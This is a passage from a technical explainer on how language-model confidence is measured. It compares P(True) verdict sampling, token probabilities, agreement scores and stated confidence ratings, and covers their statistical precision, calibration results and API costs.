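From there, adding one verdict to every answer takes ten calls and lowers the variance by about 0.0001. Adding one answer with ten verdicts takes eleven calls and lowers the variance by about 0.0011, roughly ten times as much. The table shows four ways to use 110 calls on this question.

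| Answers (N) | Verdicts per answer (M) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 1 | 0.064 |
| 22 | 4 | 0.080 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 54 | 0.236 |

If generating an answer takes c times as much compute as generating a verdict, the best number of verdicts per answer is about √(cV/A). In the example, with equal compute for each, that is 1.04, so one verdict per answer is best. If the answers were long and took nine times as much compute as a verdict, the best number would be about 3.

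Sampling extra answers has no advantage when the model gives the same answer every time. A is then zero and the precision depends only on the total number of verdicts, so it's more efficient to sample one answer and use the remaining calls for verdicts. With only one verdict per answer, each answer also gets a score of either 0 or 1, which is of little use to somebody who wants to know how sure the model is of "Canberra" in particular.

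When answers are short and often repeat, a user can reduce the number of calls by collecting one set of verdicts per distinct answer. The example has three distinct answers, so ten verdicts on each take 40 calls, including the ten that produced the answers. The estimate then weights the three shares by how often each answer came up, and its standard error rises only from 0.110 to about 0.125.

Using token probabilities saves many more calls. The full procedure takes N + NM calls, or 110 when N and M are both 10. Reading one token probability for each answer takes 2N calls, or 20, and removes the verdict noise. The standard error in the example would be 0.105, slightly lower than with 110 calls. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a design, with one True/False prompt for each sampled response. The design excludes a response from the later averaging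 if neither "True" nor "False" is among the most probable tokens.

### Temperature

The share of repeated verdicts that are "True" reproduces the token-probability version of P(True) only at a temperature of 1. An answer with a P(True) of 0.8 would get "True" 94% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 67% of the time at 2.

At temperature zero, an answer with a P(True) of 0.51 and another with 0.99 both get "True" every time, so 100 verdicts give the user almost no more information than one. Models on a provider's servers can still vary slightly at this setting, which *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) attributes to batching requests and to designs that route each token through only part of the model. This variation may flip a verdict when P(True) is close to 0.5, but there is no reason to expect the share of flips to equal P(True).

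*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) reports a similar pattern when models judge responses. Calibration was worst at temperature zero and best near 0.7 for most models.

Temperature 0 doesn't distort a token probability if the interface reports the probability from before the temperature adjustment. So when a paper reports "temperature 0" for its verification prompt, its measurement may be sound or nearly useless, depending on whether the experimenters read the token probabilities or counted how often the model answered "True".

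Some providers don't let the user choose the temperature. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that the interface for Claude Sonnet 5 didn't accept an explicit temperature, so every call used the provider's default.

Another setting, top-p, can distort the verdicts in the same way. It limits sampling to the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach a given total. At a top-p of 0.7, an answer with a P(True) of 0.8 always gets "True", because that word reaches the total by itself. Tian and colleagues used the defaults, 1.0 for OpenAI's models and 0.7 for Claude. They reported repeated verdicts only for ChatGPT, so top-p didn't affect those results, but it is worth checking when repeating the method on another model.

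### Reasoning before the verdict

If a model reasons before giving its verdict, each call samples a new chain of reasoning as well as a verdict. The share of "True" verdicts then estimates how often the model judges the answer true after reasoning. This is a separate quantity from the P(True) of the same model when it must reply immediately, and the two can differ a good deal because the reasoning may uncover an error.

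Token probabilities also save few calls when the model reasons before giving its verdict. In the earlier example, where the token probability was 0.99 in 70% of replies and 0.02 in the rest, a single verdict has a variance of 0.210 and a single token probability has a variance of 0.198. Reading the probability therefore reduces the variance by only about 6%, and a precise score takes nearly as many calls as it would with verdicts alone. The comparison between 20 calls and 110 applies only to models that give the verdict directly.

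### Agreement between answers

Another way to use repeated answers is to count how many agree, without asking for a verdict. Self-consistency applies this idea by sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the most common final answer. For one-word answers, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) samples 20 answers and reports the most frequent one, with its frequency as the confidence. Grouping answers by meaning lets "Washington" and "George Washington" count towards the same total.

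In the Canberra example, six of the ten answers agree, so the agreement score is 0.6, which estimates how often the model gives its most common answer. The question-level P(True) of 0.65 is close here, but the two scores can differ in either direction. If a model answered "Sydney" every time but its verdicts were "True" only 30% of the time, its agreement score would be 1.0 and its question-level P(True) would be 0.30.

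The opposite happens when a question has several right answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* illustrates this with two questions about headache drugs. Asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, a model answers acetaminophen 18 times out of 20, so its agreement score is 0.9. Asked to name an over-the-counter drug for a headache, it answers acetaminophen 6 times and ibuprofen 12 times. Again 18 of the 20 answers are right, but the agreement score for acetaminophen is 0.3. Verdicts are less affected because each one concerns a single answer, and acetaminophen is correct whether or not ibuprofen is too.

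For Llama 3.1 8B, agreement was 5.6 percentage points lower on questions with six correct answers than on questions with one. The drop was nearly three times as large for the 70B version. The experimenters suggest that the larger model knows more of the right answers.

Agreement also depends heavily on the sampling temperature. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that agreement on forecasting questions fell from 66% at a temperature of 0.2 to 30% at 2.0. Accuracy stayed at about 37% up to a temperature of roughly 1.6, so most of the fall in agreement did not reflect worse answers. By the formula above, question-level P(True) would also stay level over that range, as long as the rates at which the model approves right answers and wrong answers did not change.

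Measuring agreement takes only N calls to sample the answers, compared with N + NM for repeated verdicts, but it also requires deciding which answers mean the same thing. Tian and colleagues used a language model for this, which adds calls when the wordings differ. They tried 20 answers per question instead of 10 with ChatGPT and found no meaningful improvement in calibration. Doubling the number of answers cuts the random error in each score by about 30%, so the remaining miscalibration probably came from the model's consistent errors, which further sampling would reproduce.

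## P(Correct): asking for a probability in one prompt

P(Correct) needs only one prompt, and the software reads the number from the text of the reply. This example closely follows the prompt that ffrench-Constant and colleagues used in ConfidenceBench, their test of stated confidence:

```
What is the capital of Australia?
(A) Sydney
(B) Canberra
(C) Melbourne
(D) Perth

Choose one option and estimate the probability that your choice is right,
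as a whole number from 0 to 100. Use 100 if you are certain and 25 if you
are guessing. Reply only with JSON in this form:
{"answer": "A", "probability": 75}
```

A reply might be `{"answer": "B", "probability": 85}`. JSON is a standard format for labelled data, so a program can extract both values without interpreting a sentence. The program then marks B as right, divides 85 by 100 and records a P(Correct) of 0.85.

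Some replies contain no usable answer, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues score each of these as a random choice with a confidence of 25%. Leaving them out would inflate the score of a model that refuses hard questions and answers easy ones. Claude models almost never refused, but GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time. Most refusals came on questions about the exact wording of well-known books, usually because the model declined to reproduce copyrighted text.

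### The name

"P(Correct)" is not a standard name. Most researchers, including ffrench-Constant and colleagues, call the number verbalized confidence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, calls it verbal confidence and defines confidence as "an estimate of the probability that a chosen answer is correct". Kumaran also writes "P(correct)", but uses it for the probability the model is estimating, not the number it states.

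The usual name, "verbalized confidence", is ambiguous too. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) uses it for both a written percentage and P(True), and its results on open models come mostly from P(True). Two papers that report "verbalized confidence" may therefore have measured different things, and readers can tell only by looking at the prompts.

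### Variants of the prompt

The order of the answer and the number matters because a model writes from left to right, so a number written before the answer can depend only on the question. The earlier model answers "Canberra" six times out of ten. If it is well calibrated, a number written first should be about 0.6 every time, while a number written after the answer should be high for "Canberra" and low for "Sydney". The number written first is a stated version of P(IK), the prediction made before any answer, so swapping the two fields in the JSON example turns one measure into the other. The difference is less clear when a model reasons before it replies, because it may already have settled on an answer.

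Some prompts leave the answer out. An "answerless" prompt in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) shows only the question and asks whether a named model will respond correctly. The resulting estimate applies to the question rather than to a specific answer, regardless of how the reply is worded.

In another variant, the model gives the number in response to a second prompt, after it has answered the question. Kumaran shows the model the question, the options and its previous answer, and asks how likely that answer is to be correct. This resembles the verification prompt of Kadavath and colleagues, except that the model rates the answer instead of judging it true or false. Asking for the rating can't affect the answer, because the model has already given it. The same prompt can also collect ratings of another model's answers.

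A prompt can instead ask for several guesses with a probability for each, as one of Tian and colleagues' prompts did. The reply might be "Canberra 70%, Sydney 20%, Melbourne 10%". For questions with a fixed set of answers, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) asks for one probability per label, such as "Yes" and "No" for a question about a patient. Listing alternatives may make the model consider them, but the model can also make the numbers add up to 100% by simple arithmetic, so a total of 100% is poor evidence that it has weighed the alternatives properly.

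Another prompt in the same study tells the model that its probabilities will be scored by squared error, which rewards honest probabilities. But a model that is only answering a prompt never receives the score, so any benefit must come from how it responds to the wording.

The scale can be a number from 0 to 100 or a set of labelled classes. Kumaran uses ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and converts each to the middle of its range. "Almost certain" becomes 0.95, so no answer can score above 0.95 or below 0.05. A finer scale allows finer distinctions, but the model may not make them. The rating prompt in *Generalized Correctness Models* asks for a percentage with two decimal places, but the decimals add no information if the model writes "95.00%" for most answers.

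That prompt also asks for a short analysis before the number, so the number depends on which analysis the model happens to write, as verdicts do. Kumaran's prompts for models without a reasoning mode forbid any explanation.

### Why the number is not a token probability

When a model writes "85", it chooses those characters in the same way as any other text. The probability of the token "85" is the chance that the model writes that number, and it has no fixed relation to the 85% that the number expresses. Suppose that, after "probability":, a model gives these probabilities to the next token:

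| Number written | Token probability |
|---|---|
| 95 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 0.30 |
| 85 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.05 |

At temperature 0, the model always writes 95. At temperature 1, it writes 95 half the time, and the average over many replies is 92.25. A user with access to token probabilities can compute this average from a single reply if the vocabulary has one token for each number. It is still an average of the confidence the model writes down, and P(True) for the same answer could be quite different.

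*Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports that a Claude model's repeated ratings for the same question had an average standard deviation of 0.021 on MMLU-Pro, a set of mostly ten-option questions that require reasoning, and 0.127 on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. A single rating on GPQA was thus roughly as noisy as the share of "True" among ten verdicts on an answer with a P(True) of 0.8, and a single rating on MMLU-Pro was far less noisy. Low noise is not evidence of accuracy, because a model that always writes 95 has no random error.

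Written probabilities also tend to be round. People usually write "90%" or "95%" and rarely "87%", and models probably learn this habit from human text. If most ratings fall on a few values, many answers tie, and no threshold can separate the tied answers. Wang and Stengel-Eskin call this saturation.

Training a raw text predictor to act as an assistant also seems to raise its stated confidence. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) report that the assistant version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, stated an average confidence of 88%, compared with 59% to 67% for the raw version, depending on the questions. Assistants are also more accurate in some settings, so part of this rise could be justified.

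### Small models

The bunching is worst in small models. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested open assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters in a preregistered experiment. Between 87% and 97% of their numerical ratings were at or close to the maximum. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, so right answers tended to get slightly higher ratings than wrong ones. But the few lower ratings produced most of that difference, and a user who wanted to check the least certain fifth of the answers would have had to pick many of them at random.

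Replacing the numbers with ten labelled classes lowered most models' answer accuracy from 59–76% to 0.2–4.2%. One model still got 65.2% right, so the problem was how the other models handled this particular prompt, not labelled classes in general. Kumaran avoided it by asking for the class in a separate call.

A small model's internal signals can predict its errors better than its stated ratings do. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Google's open model Gemma 3 4B 1,000 trivia questions. It answered 57.2% correctly, but 97.7% of its ratings were at the top of the scale, and the ratings had an AUROC of 0.554. The entropy of the first token's probabilities, which is higher when the probability is spread over more possible tokens, had an AUROC of 0.701. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the model's internal activations, reached 0.805.

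Cacioli then tried to train the model to give better confidence ratings. The model answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the target rating, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Following the registered plan, Cacioli kept only the questions on which the model's most common answer was correct. This left nearly all the targets high, so the model learned to give high ratings, and AUROC fell to 0.509.

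After Cacioli put the other questions back, AUROC rose to 0.774, but this was an exploratory result on a single model, and accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points. The ratings took only two values in practice. Of the 498 answers rated 95%, 77.1% were right, compared with 22.3% of the 494 rated 5%. The user can therefore separate the answers into two groups but can't choose a stricter or looser threshold. The method also needs training questions with known answers, which P(Correct) doesn't otherwise need.

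Miao and Ungar investigated why the internal information isn't reflected in the written number. They compared prompts that asked for only an answer, only a confidence rating, or both. In the raw version of Qwen2.5-7B, they fitted one probe to the model's accuracy and another to its stated confidence. Each probe defines a direction among the activations, and the cosine similarity of two directions ranges from 1 if they are the same to −1 if they are opposite. The similarity here was below 0.04, so the direction that predicted accuracy was nearly unrelated to the one that predicted the rating.

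They also derived the two directions by subtracting average activations, and the similarity then depended on the prompt. It reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 when it answered and rated in the same reply. Miao and Ungar conclude that solving a problem and rating it together damages the rating. But the comparison changes two things, because the rating-only prompt contains no answer and so measures confidence in the question. The two extremes also come from different layers. The result is a good reason to test a separate rating prompt, but it doesn't measure how much better the ratings would be.

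### ConfidenceBench

Larger models can use much more of the scale. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each at a temperature of 1. They wrote the questions themselves and kept them private, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. There were 50 questions of each kind:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after somebody turns over a mug with a hole in it
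- calculations that require high precision
- recall of a particular word in a well-known book
- facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day

One human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute per question. The last column of the table gives the Brier score each respondent would have got by always stating a confidence equal to its own accuracy. For an accuracy of a, that score is a(1 − a).

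| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
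| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.6, but the two have the same Brier score because Claude's ratings improved more on giving every answer the same rating. The volunteer's ratings improved on that constant by 0.103, more than any model's in the study. Flash-Lite would have scored much better by writing 55% every time. Nearly all of its ratings were close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little relation to whether its answers were right.

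The mixture of questions probably makes the ratings look more informative than they would be on a single subject. The calculations were easy for most models, and the wording of a question about a kiosk shows that it calls for a guess. A model can therefore get a respectable Brier score by writing a number near 100 for calculations and 25 for guesses, even if its ratings don't separate its right calculations from its wrong ones. The better models wrote 25% for most of the unknowable questions, although more than 25% of their guesses were right.

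GPT-5's Brier score also depended on how much it reasoned. It was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. The last two differ by less than the variation between runs, so the benefit seems to come from moving beyond low effort. Within each generation, the larger model scored better. Flash-Lite scored worse than both Gemini 2.5 models, despite being released later.

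### Comparing the rating with ratings of other answers

A rating of 90% means less if the model would also give 90% to a different answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin suggest that a model tends to accept a claim it knows little about just because it is in the prompt. Their example is a model that doesn't know when the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born and gives 60% to 1980 and 60% to 1990. Both can't be right, so their probabilities should not add up to more than 100%.

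Their method, Distractor-Normalized Coherence (DiNCo), uses the excess to correct the rating. The model proposes alternative answers and rates each one in a separate prompt, where it can't adjust the numbers to fit together. If c₀ is the confidence in the original answer and c₁ to c_K are the confidences in the alternatives, the corrected confidence is

c₀ / max(1, c₀ + c₁ + … + c_K)

Suppose a model states 90% for "Canberra", 60% for "Sydney" and 30% for "Melbourne". The total is 1.8, so the confidence in "Canberra" falls to 0.50. If the alternatives had received 6% and 4%, the total would have been 1.0 and the confidence would have stayed at 0.90. The maximum in the formula prevents a total below 1 from raising the confidence.

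Alternatives that mean the same thing would inflate the total, so a separate language classifier gives less weight to alternatives that repeat one another or don't contradict the original answer. DiNCo then averages the corrected confidence with the share of sampled answers that agree with the original.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin measured saturation by the share of answer pairs with different scores. For Qwen3-8B on trivia questions, DiNCo raised that share from 67.0% with P(True) to 99.8%. Stated numbers can be far more saturated than P(True) scores. Kumaran found that over 98% of the ratings from Gemma 4 31B on MMLU-Pro were exactly 100, so fewer than 4% of pairs could have differed.

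DiNCo was also tested in a version that needs only the model's text output, with probabilities the model states in place of P(True). The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models. DiNCo used five sampled answers and five alternatives for each question.

| Method | GPT-4.1: ECE | GPT-4.1: AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash: ECE | Gemini 2.5 Flash: AUROC |
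|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several guesses in one prompt | 0.338 | 0.632 | 0.535 | 0.566 |
| Agreement between sampled answers | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |
| Corrected ratings alone | 0.213 | 0.607 | 0.208 | 0.595 |
| DiNCo, text only | 0.161 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.697 |

DiNCo had the lowest calibration error for both models, but sampling ten answers and counting how many agreed was better at identifying the answers most likely to be wrong. With token probabilities, DiNCo's AUROC rose to 0.786 and 0.762, which suggests that the weaker ranking came from the stated probabilities rather than from comparing alternatives. Either way, DiNCo takes about ten calls, so it loses P(Correct)'s main advantage of needing only one.

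### Confidence and commitment

All of these tests treat the stated number as an estimate of correctness. Kumaran asked whether the number is better understood as a sign that the model is prepared to stand by its answer. In the experiment, a model answered a question and then rated the answer in a separate call. In a third call, it saw the answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or abstain. The rating prompt didn't mention this choice.

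Kumaran computed two AUROCs from the same ratings. One is the usual AUROC for correctness. The other, the AUROC for commitment, is the chance that an answer the model later commits to has a higher rating than one it withholds. The experiment covered four models answering without reasoning and four reasoning models, on up to four sets of questions. Across 46 combinations of model, questions, prompt and rating scale, the AUROC for commitment was 0.16 higher on average.

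Token probabilities gave different results. For the models that answered without reasoning, Kumaran took the probability of the chosen option and calibrated it on separate questions. This probability predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for numerical ratings and 0.53 to 0.65 for labelled classes. It predicted commitment about as well, with an average difference of 0.015.

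The gap of 0.16 doesn't settle the question by itself, because a gap can appear even when ratings reflect only correctness. For example, if a model withholds every answer it rates below 70%, its ratings predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, even if they are also the best estimates of correctness it could give. The gap shrinks if the model applies its threshold less strictly.

Kumaran therefore removed from each rating the part that the token probability could predict. For the labelled classes, the remainder still predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49). If ratings were only noisy estimates of correctness, the remainder should have predicted neither. Part of a rating therefore seems to reflect the model's readiness to commit and to be unrelated to whether the answer is right.

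This conclusion assumes that token probabilities capture the model's information about whether its answer is correct, which is a weaker assumption for reasoning models. Their ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare them. The experiment also had models rate a fixed answer in a second prompt, so a number that a model writes alongside its answer might behave somewhat differently.

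Ratings that predict whether a model will commit to an answer also carry some information about correctness, because every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones. But a rating of "95%" doesn't necessarily mean that 95% of such answers are correct, since part of it reflects how likely the model is to give the answer rather than withhold it.

### Does confidence control abstention?

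An earlier experiment supports the view that models use some form of confidence to decide whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) changed the confidence inside Gemma 3 27B to see how this affected its behavior. They gave the model four-option questions with "abstain" as a fifth choice. They averaged its activations on 25 questions where it was confident and on 25 where it was not, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model processes a new question, a technique called activation steering, should make it more or less confident.

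Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. These changes show that the internal state affects the decision to abstain, which correlation alone couldn't have shown.

However, the direction came from token probabilities, not stated ratings. "Confident" meant that the best answer had a much higher probability than the option to abstain. The direction may therefore include a preference for or against abstaining, which would change the abstention rate even if confidence in the answers played no part. When the model went from answering about a third of the questions to 93%, its accuracy on those it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. The state that controlled abstention therefore did little to separate right answers from wrong ones,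 which fits Kumaran's later finding.

In the same study, stated ratings helped to predict abstention in all four models tested, even after accounting for token probabilities. Kumaran later tested for a causal link in Gemma 4 31B by deriving a direction from answers with high and low ratings and removing the part shared with token probabilities. Steering the model towards low ratings made it abstain more often. The effect of steering towards high ratings was smaller, perhaps because the model seldom abstained to begin with. Kumaran claims only that the rating and the decision to abstain depend on a common internal state, not that writing the rating causes the decision.

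If a model should answer only when its confidence is above a threshold, asking for the number and applying the threshold in software at least ensures that the rule is followed exactly. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues instead told GPT-4o to apply the threshold itself. When its calibrated token probability was 80%, the model abstained half of the time at a stated threshold of only 46%, although the instruction required it to answer. With Gemma 3 27B, the same instruction had almost no effect until the threshold reached 80%. The wording mattered a great deal, since with 13 of 20 rewordings the model abstained on more than 80% of the questions at a threshold of 100%.

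## What each measure costs on open and proprietary models

Providers of proprietary models charge by the token, with one price for input (the prompt) and a higher one for output (the reply). For calls of the same length,

cost = calls × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

If a method uses calls of different lengths, one applies the formula to each kind and adds the results.

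The table gives the cost of 1,000 questions, without reasoning and with 500 reasoning tokens in every call. The costs are based on hypothetical prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, twice what *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists for Claude Sonnet 5.5. They also assume that an answer takes 150 input tokens and 20 output tokens, a verdict takes 200 and 1, and a reply with both an answer and P(Correct) takes 180 and 30.

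| Method | Calls per question | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with no score | 1 | $1.00 | $11.00 |
| P(Correct) | 1 | $1.32 | $11.32 |
| P(True), one answer and one verdict | 2 | $1.82 | $21.82 |
| Ten verdicts on one answer | 11 | $9.20 | $119.20 |
| Ten answers, one token probability for each | 20 | $18.20 | $218.20 |
| Ten answers, ten verdicts on each | 110 | $92.00 | $1,192.00 |

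Without reasoning, the full sampling procedure costs about 70 times as much as P(Correct) because it makes 110 calls. True/False verdicts are the cheapest calls in the example, at $0.82 per 1,000. Making 110 requests for P(Correct) would cost more than the full procedure, at $145.

Some researchers do repeat the request for a stated number. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) averages the ratings from several runs of the same prompt. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) collects 50 answers per question from each of five commercial models, with a stated percentage in each reply. At the prices above, that would cost $66 per 1,000 questions for each model, or $330 for all five. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that, in classification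 tasks, sampling repeated labels took about four times as many tokens as asking for one label, and sampling repeated ratings about five times as many.

P(Correct) is also cheap only when the model gives it in the same call as the answer. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* asks for the probability in a separate prompt after the model has answered. If that prompt takes 200 input tokens and the reply takes 5, the probability costs $0.90 per 1,000 questions, slightly more than a verdict.

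Long answers increase the difference in cost between the two measures, because P(True) requires the model to read the answer again before giving a verdict. With answers of 500 tokens instead of 20, the answers alone cost $10.60 per 1,000 questions. P(Correct) still adds $0.32, but P(True) now adds $2.74, about a quarter of the cost of the answers.

A long answer may also contain several claims that need separate checks. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) uses one call to write the answer, one to extract its claims and about four to verify them. It estimates the total cost at about six times that of a single call. This estimate assumes every call costs the same, so it is too high if the checks end in short verdicts.

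### What reasoning adds to a bill

Providers usually bill reasoning tokens as output, so 500 of them add a cent to each call in the example. The lengths of the answer and the verdict then make little difference, and the cost depends almost entirely on the number of calls.

Models differ greatly in how much they reason. Potash (*Latent Coherence*, 2026) asked seven models for probabilities, such as the chance that a factory will close given several conflicting news reports. Six models answered 1,590 prompts each, and Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 1,890. The last column of the table scales each model's bill up to 110,000 calls, the number needed to get ten answers to each of 1,000 questions and ten verdicts on each answer. These estimates are rough because Potash's prompts were not verification prompts.

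| Model | Reasoning tokens per answer | Cost per 1,000 prompts | Cost of 110,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1,117 | $0.33 | $36 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 400 | $2.49 | $274 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4,409 | $9.13 | $1,005 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 499 | $11.08 | $1,218 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 16,872 | about $33 | about $3,700 |
| GLM 5.3 | 6,733 | $33.69 | $3,706 |
| Grok 4.7 | 7,236 | $44.30 | $4,873 |

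The table's costs for the Claude, GPT and Gemini models include a 50% discount, so the same runs would have cost twice as much at full price. DeepSeek's cost is for off-peak hours and would also have doubled at peak times.

The models that reasoned longer did not give more consistent probabilities. Potash checked whether each of seven models gave probabilities that fitted together as probability theory requires, and the two most consistent, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, reasoned the least. The models differ in many other ways, but comparing different wordings of the same question within each model also gave no evidence that longer reasoning helped.

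The cost of a prompt depends on its token count as well as the price per token, and developers divide text into tokens differently. Dai and colleagues sent identical credit-review prompts to GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which both cost $2 per million input tokens. The prompts averaged 4,800 tokens for GPT and 7,680 for Claude, so the same input cost 60% more with Claude.

### Why repetition costs less on an open model

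A language model processes a whole prompt in one forward pass. On an open model, that pass is enough to compute P(True) exactly without generating any text, whereas a hundred sampled verdicts would only approximate it.

The software can also avoid processing the same text twice. The network's intermediate results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the software can store and reuse them for any prompt that begins the same way. Suppose a 200-token verification prompt has 150 tokens of instructions and question, 20 tokens of proposed answer, and 30 tokens that ask for the verdict. A hundred separate verdicts would require processing 20,000 prompt tokens. Reading one token probability for each of ten answers would require 2,000. If the software also stores the results for the 150 tokens that all ten prompts share, it processes only 650.

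Running open models requires buying or renting hardware. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two Llama models took a combined 283 hours on one H100, a data-centre processor made by Nvidia. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that would cost $849. The experiments in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) ran 12 open models on two smaller processors and took about three weeks. Adding worked examples to the prompts made the experiments too slow.

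At the same $3 an hour, the $92 price of the example's 110,000 calls would rent a processor for about 31 hours. The processor would have to complete about one call per second to match that price. A small model that handles many short prompts in parallel should easily manage this. A large model that needs several processors has less of an advantage.

Many people pay a company by the token to run open models for them, and they can read token probabilities only if the company's interface returns them. Potash used GLM 5.3, an open model, through its developer's paid interface. The run cost $54, compared with $18 for Claude Opus 5.5, which would have cost $35 without a discount.

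### What proprietary interfaces withhold

If a proprietary interface returns log-probabilities, P(True) again takes one verification call. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) requests the log-probabilities of 20 tokens and uses the one for "A", the label for "True". Some interfaces return log-probabilities but not logits, as *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* found with two OpenAI models. P(True) doesn't need the logits, because the difference between the log-probabilities of "True" and "False" equals the difference between their logits.

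Many current models don't return token probabilities. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, queried seven commercial models in October 2026 and could get token probabilities only from GPT-4o, the oldest of them. The other six, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three Claude models, returned none. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* reports the same for Claude models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models.

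A partial list of token probabilities may be enough for P(True), which needs the probabilities of only two words. Both are usually near the top of the list if the model follows the prompt. But a method that averages over every digit a model might write needs the probabilities of all ten digits, and a partial list may omit some. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) gives this as one reason for leaving out proprietary models, although its main reason is that providers update and withdraw them, so nobody can repeat the measurements later.

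Token probabilities, when available, can also improve P(Correct). *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* weights the digits of the stated rating by their token probabilities, which spreads out scores that would otherwise bunch on a few values. This added 2.3 points to the study's summary measure of accuracy on the answers that remain after the least confident ones are discarded, with no extra inference computation.

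*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) warns that returned probabilities aren't always usable. An interface may rescale them to add up to one over the tokens it displays, or choose its replies by a rule that the probabilities don't reflect. Rescaling doesn't affect the normalized P(True), because it multiplies the probabilities of "True" and "False" by the same factor. But if the interface chooses replies by a different rule, the probabilities may not match how often the model would reply "True". *Fighting Fire with Fire* uses 30 repeated calls instead, so that the same procedure works with every provider.

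Potash reports that users can't control the temperature of most reasoning models, so they can't ensure that the share of "True" verdicts over repeated calls matches the underlying probability. Dai and colleagues found that several interfaces rejected a request to turn reasoning off. Users of those interfaces may be unable to get a verdict at the lower prices in the first table.

### Discounts and early stopping

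Providers often charge less for batches of requests that don't need an immediate reply. Potash paid half price for batches at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The same discount would reduce the cost of the full sampling procedure in the example from $92 to $46, or from $1,192 to $596 with reasoning.

Caching is a provider's version of storing shared text, with a lower price for input that the system has recently processed. It saves more when input makes up more of the bill. Without reasoning, input accounts for $86 of the $92, so charging a tenth of the normal price for all of it would reduce the total to $14.60. With reasoning, the same discount would only reduce the bill from $1,192 to about $1,115, because nearly all of the cost is output. Both savings are best cases, because the prompts are short and may fall below a provider's minimum length for caching.

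A user can also stop sampling once further calls are unlikely to change the result. In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) estimated how often each model answered each question correctly. For open models, they sampled a fixed number of answers, such as 20 per question for a small Llama model. For proprietary models, they sampled a minimum number of answers and stopped if at least one was right. Otherwise, they continued until they got a right answer or reached a maximum number of attempts. They did this because calls to proprietary models were expensive and those models were usually accurate.

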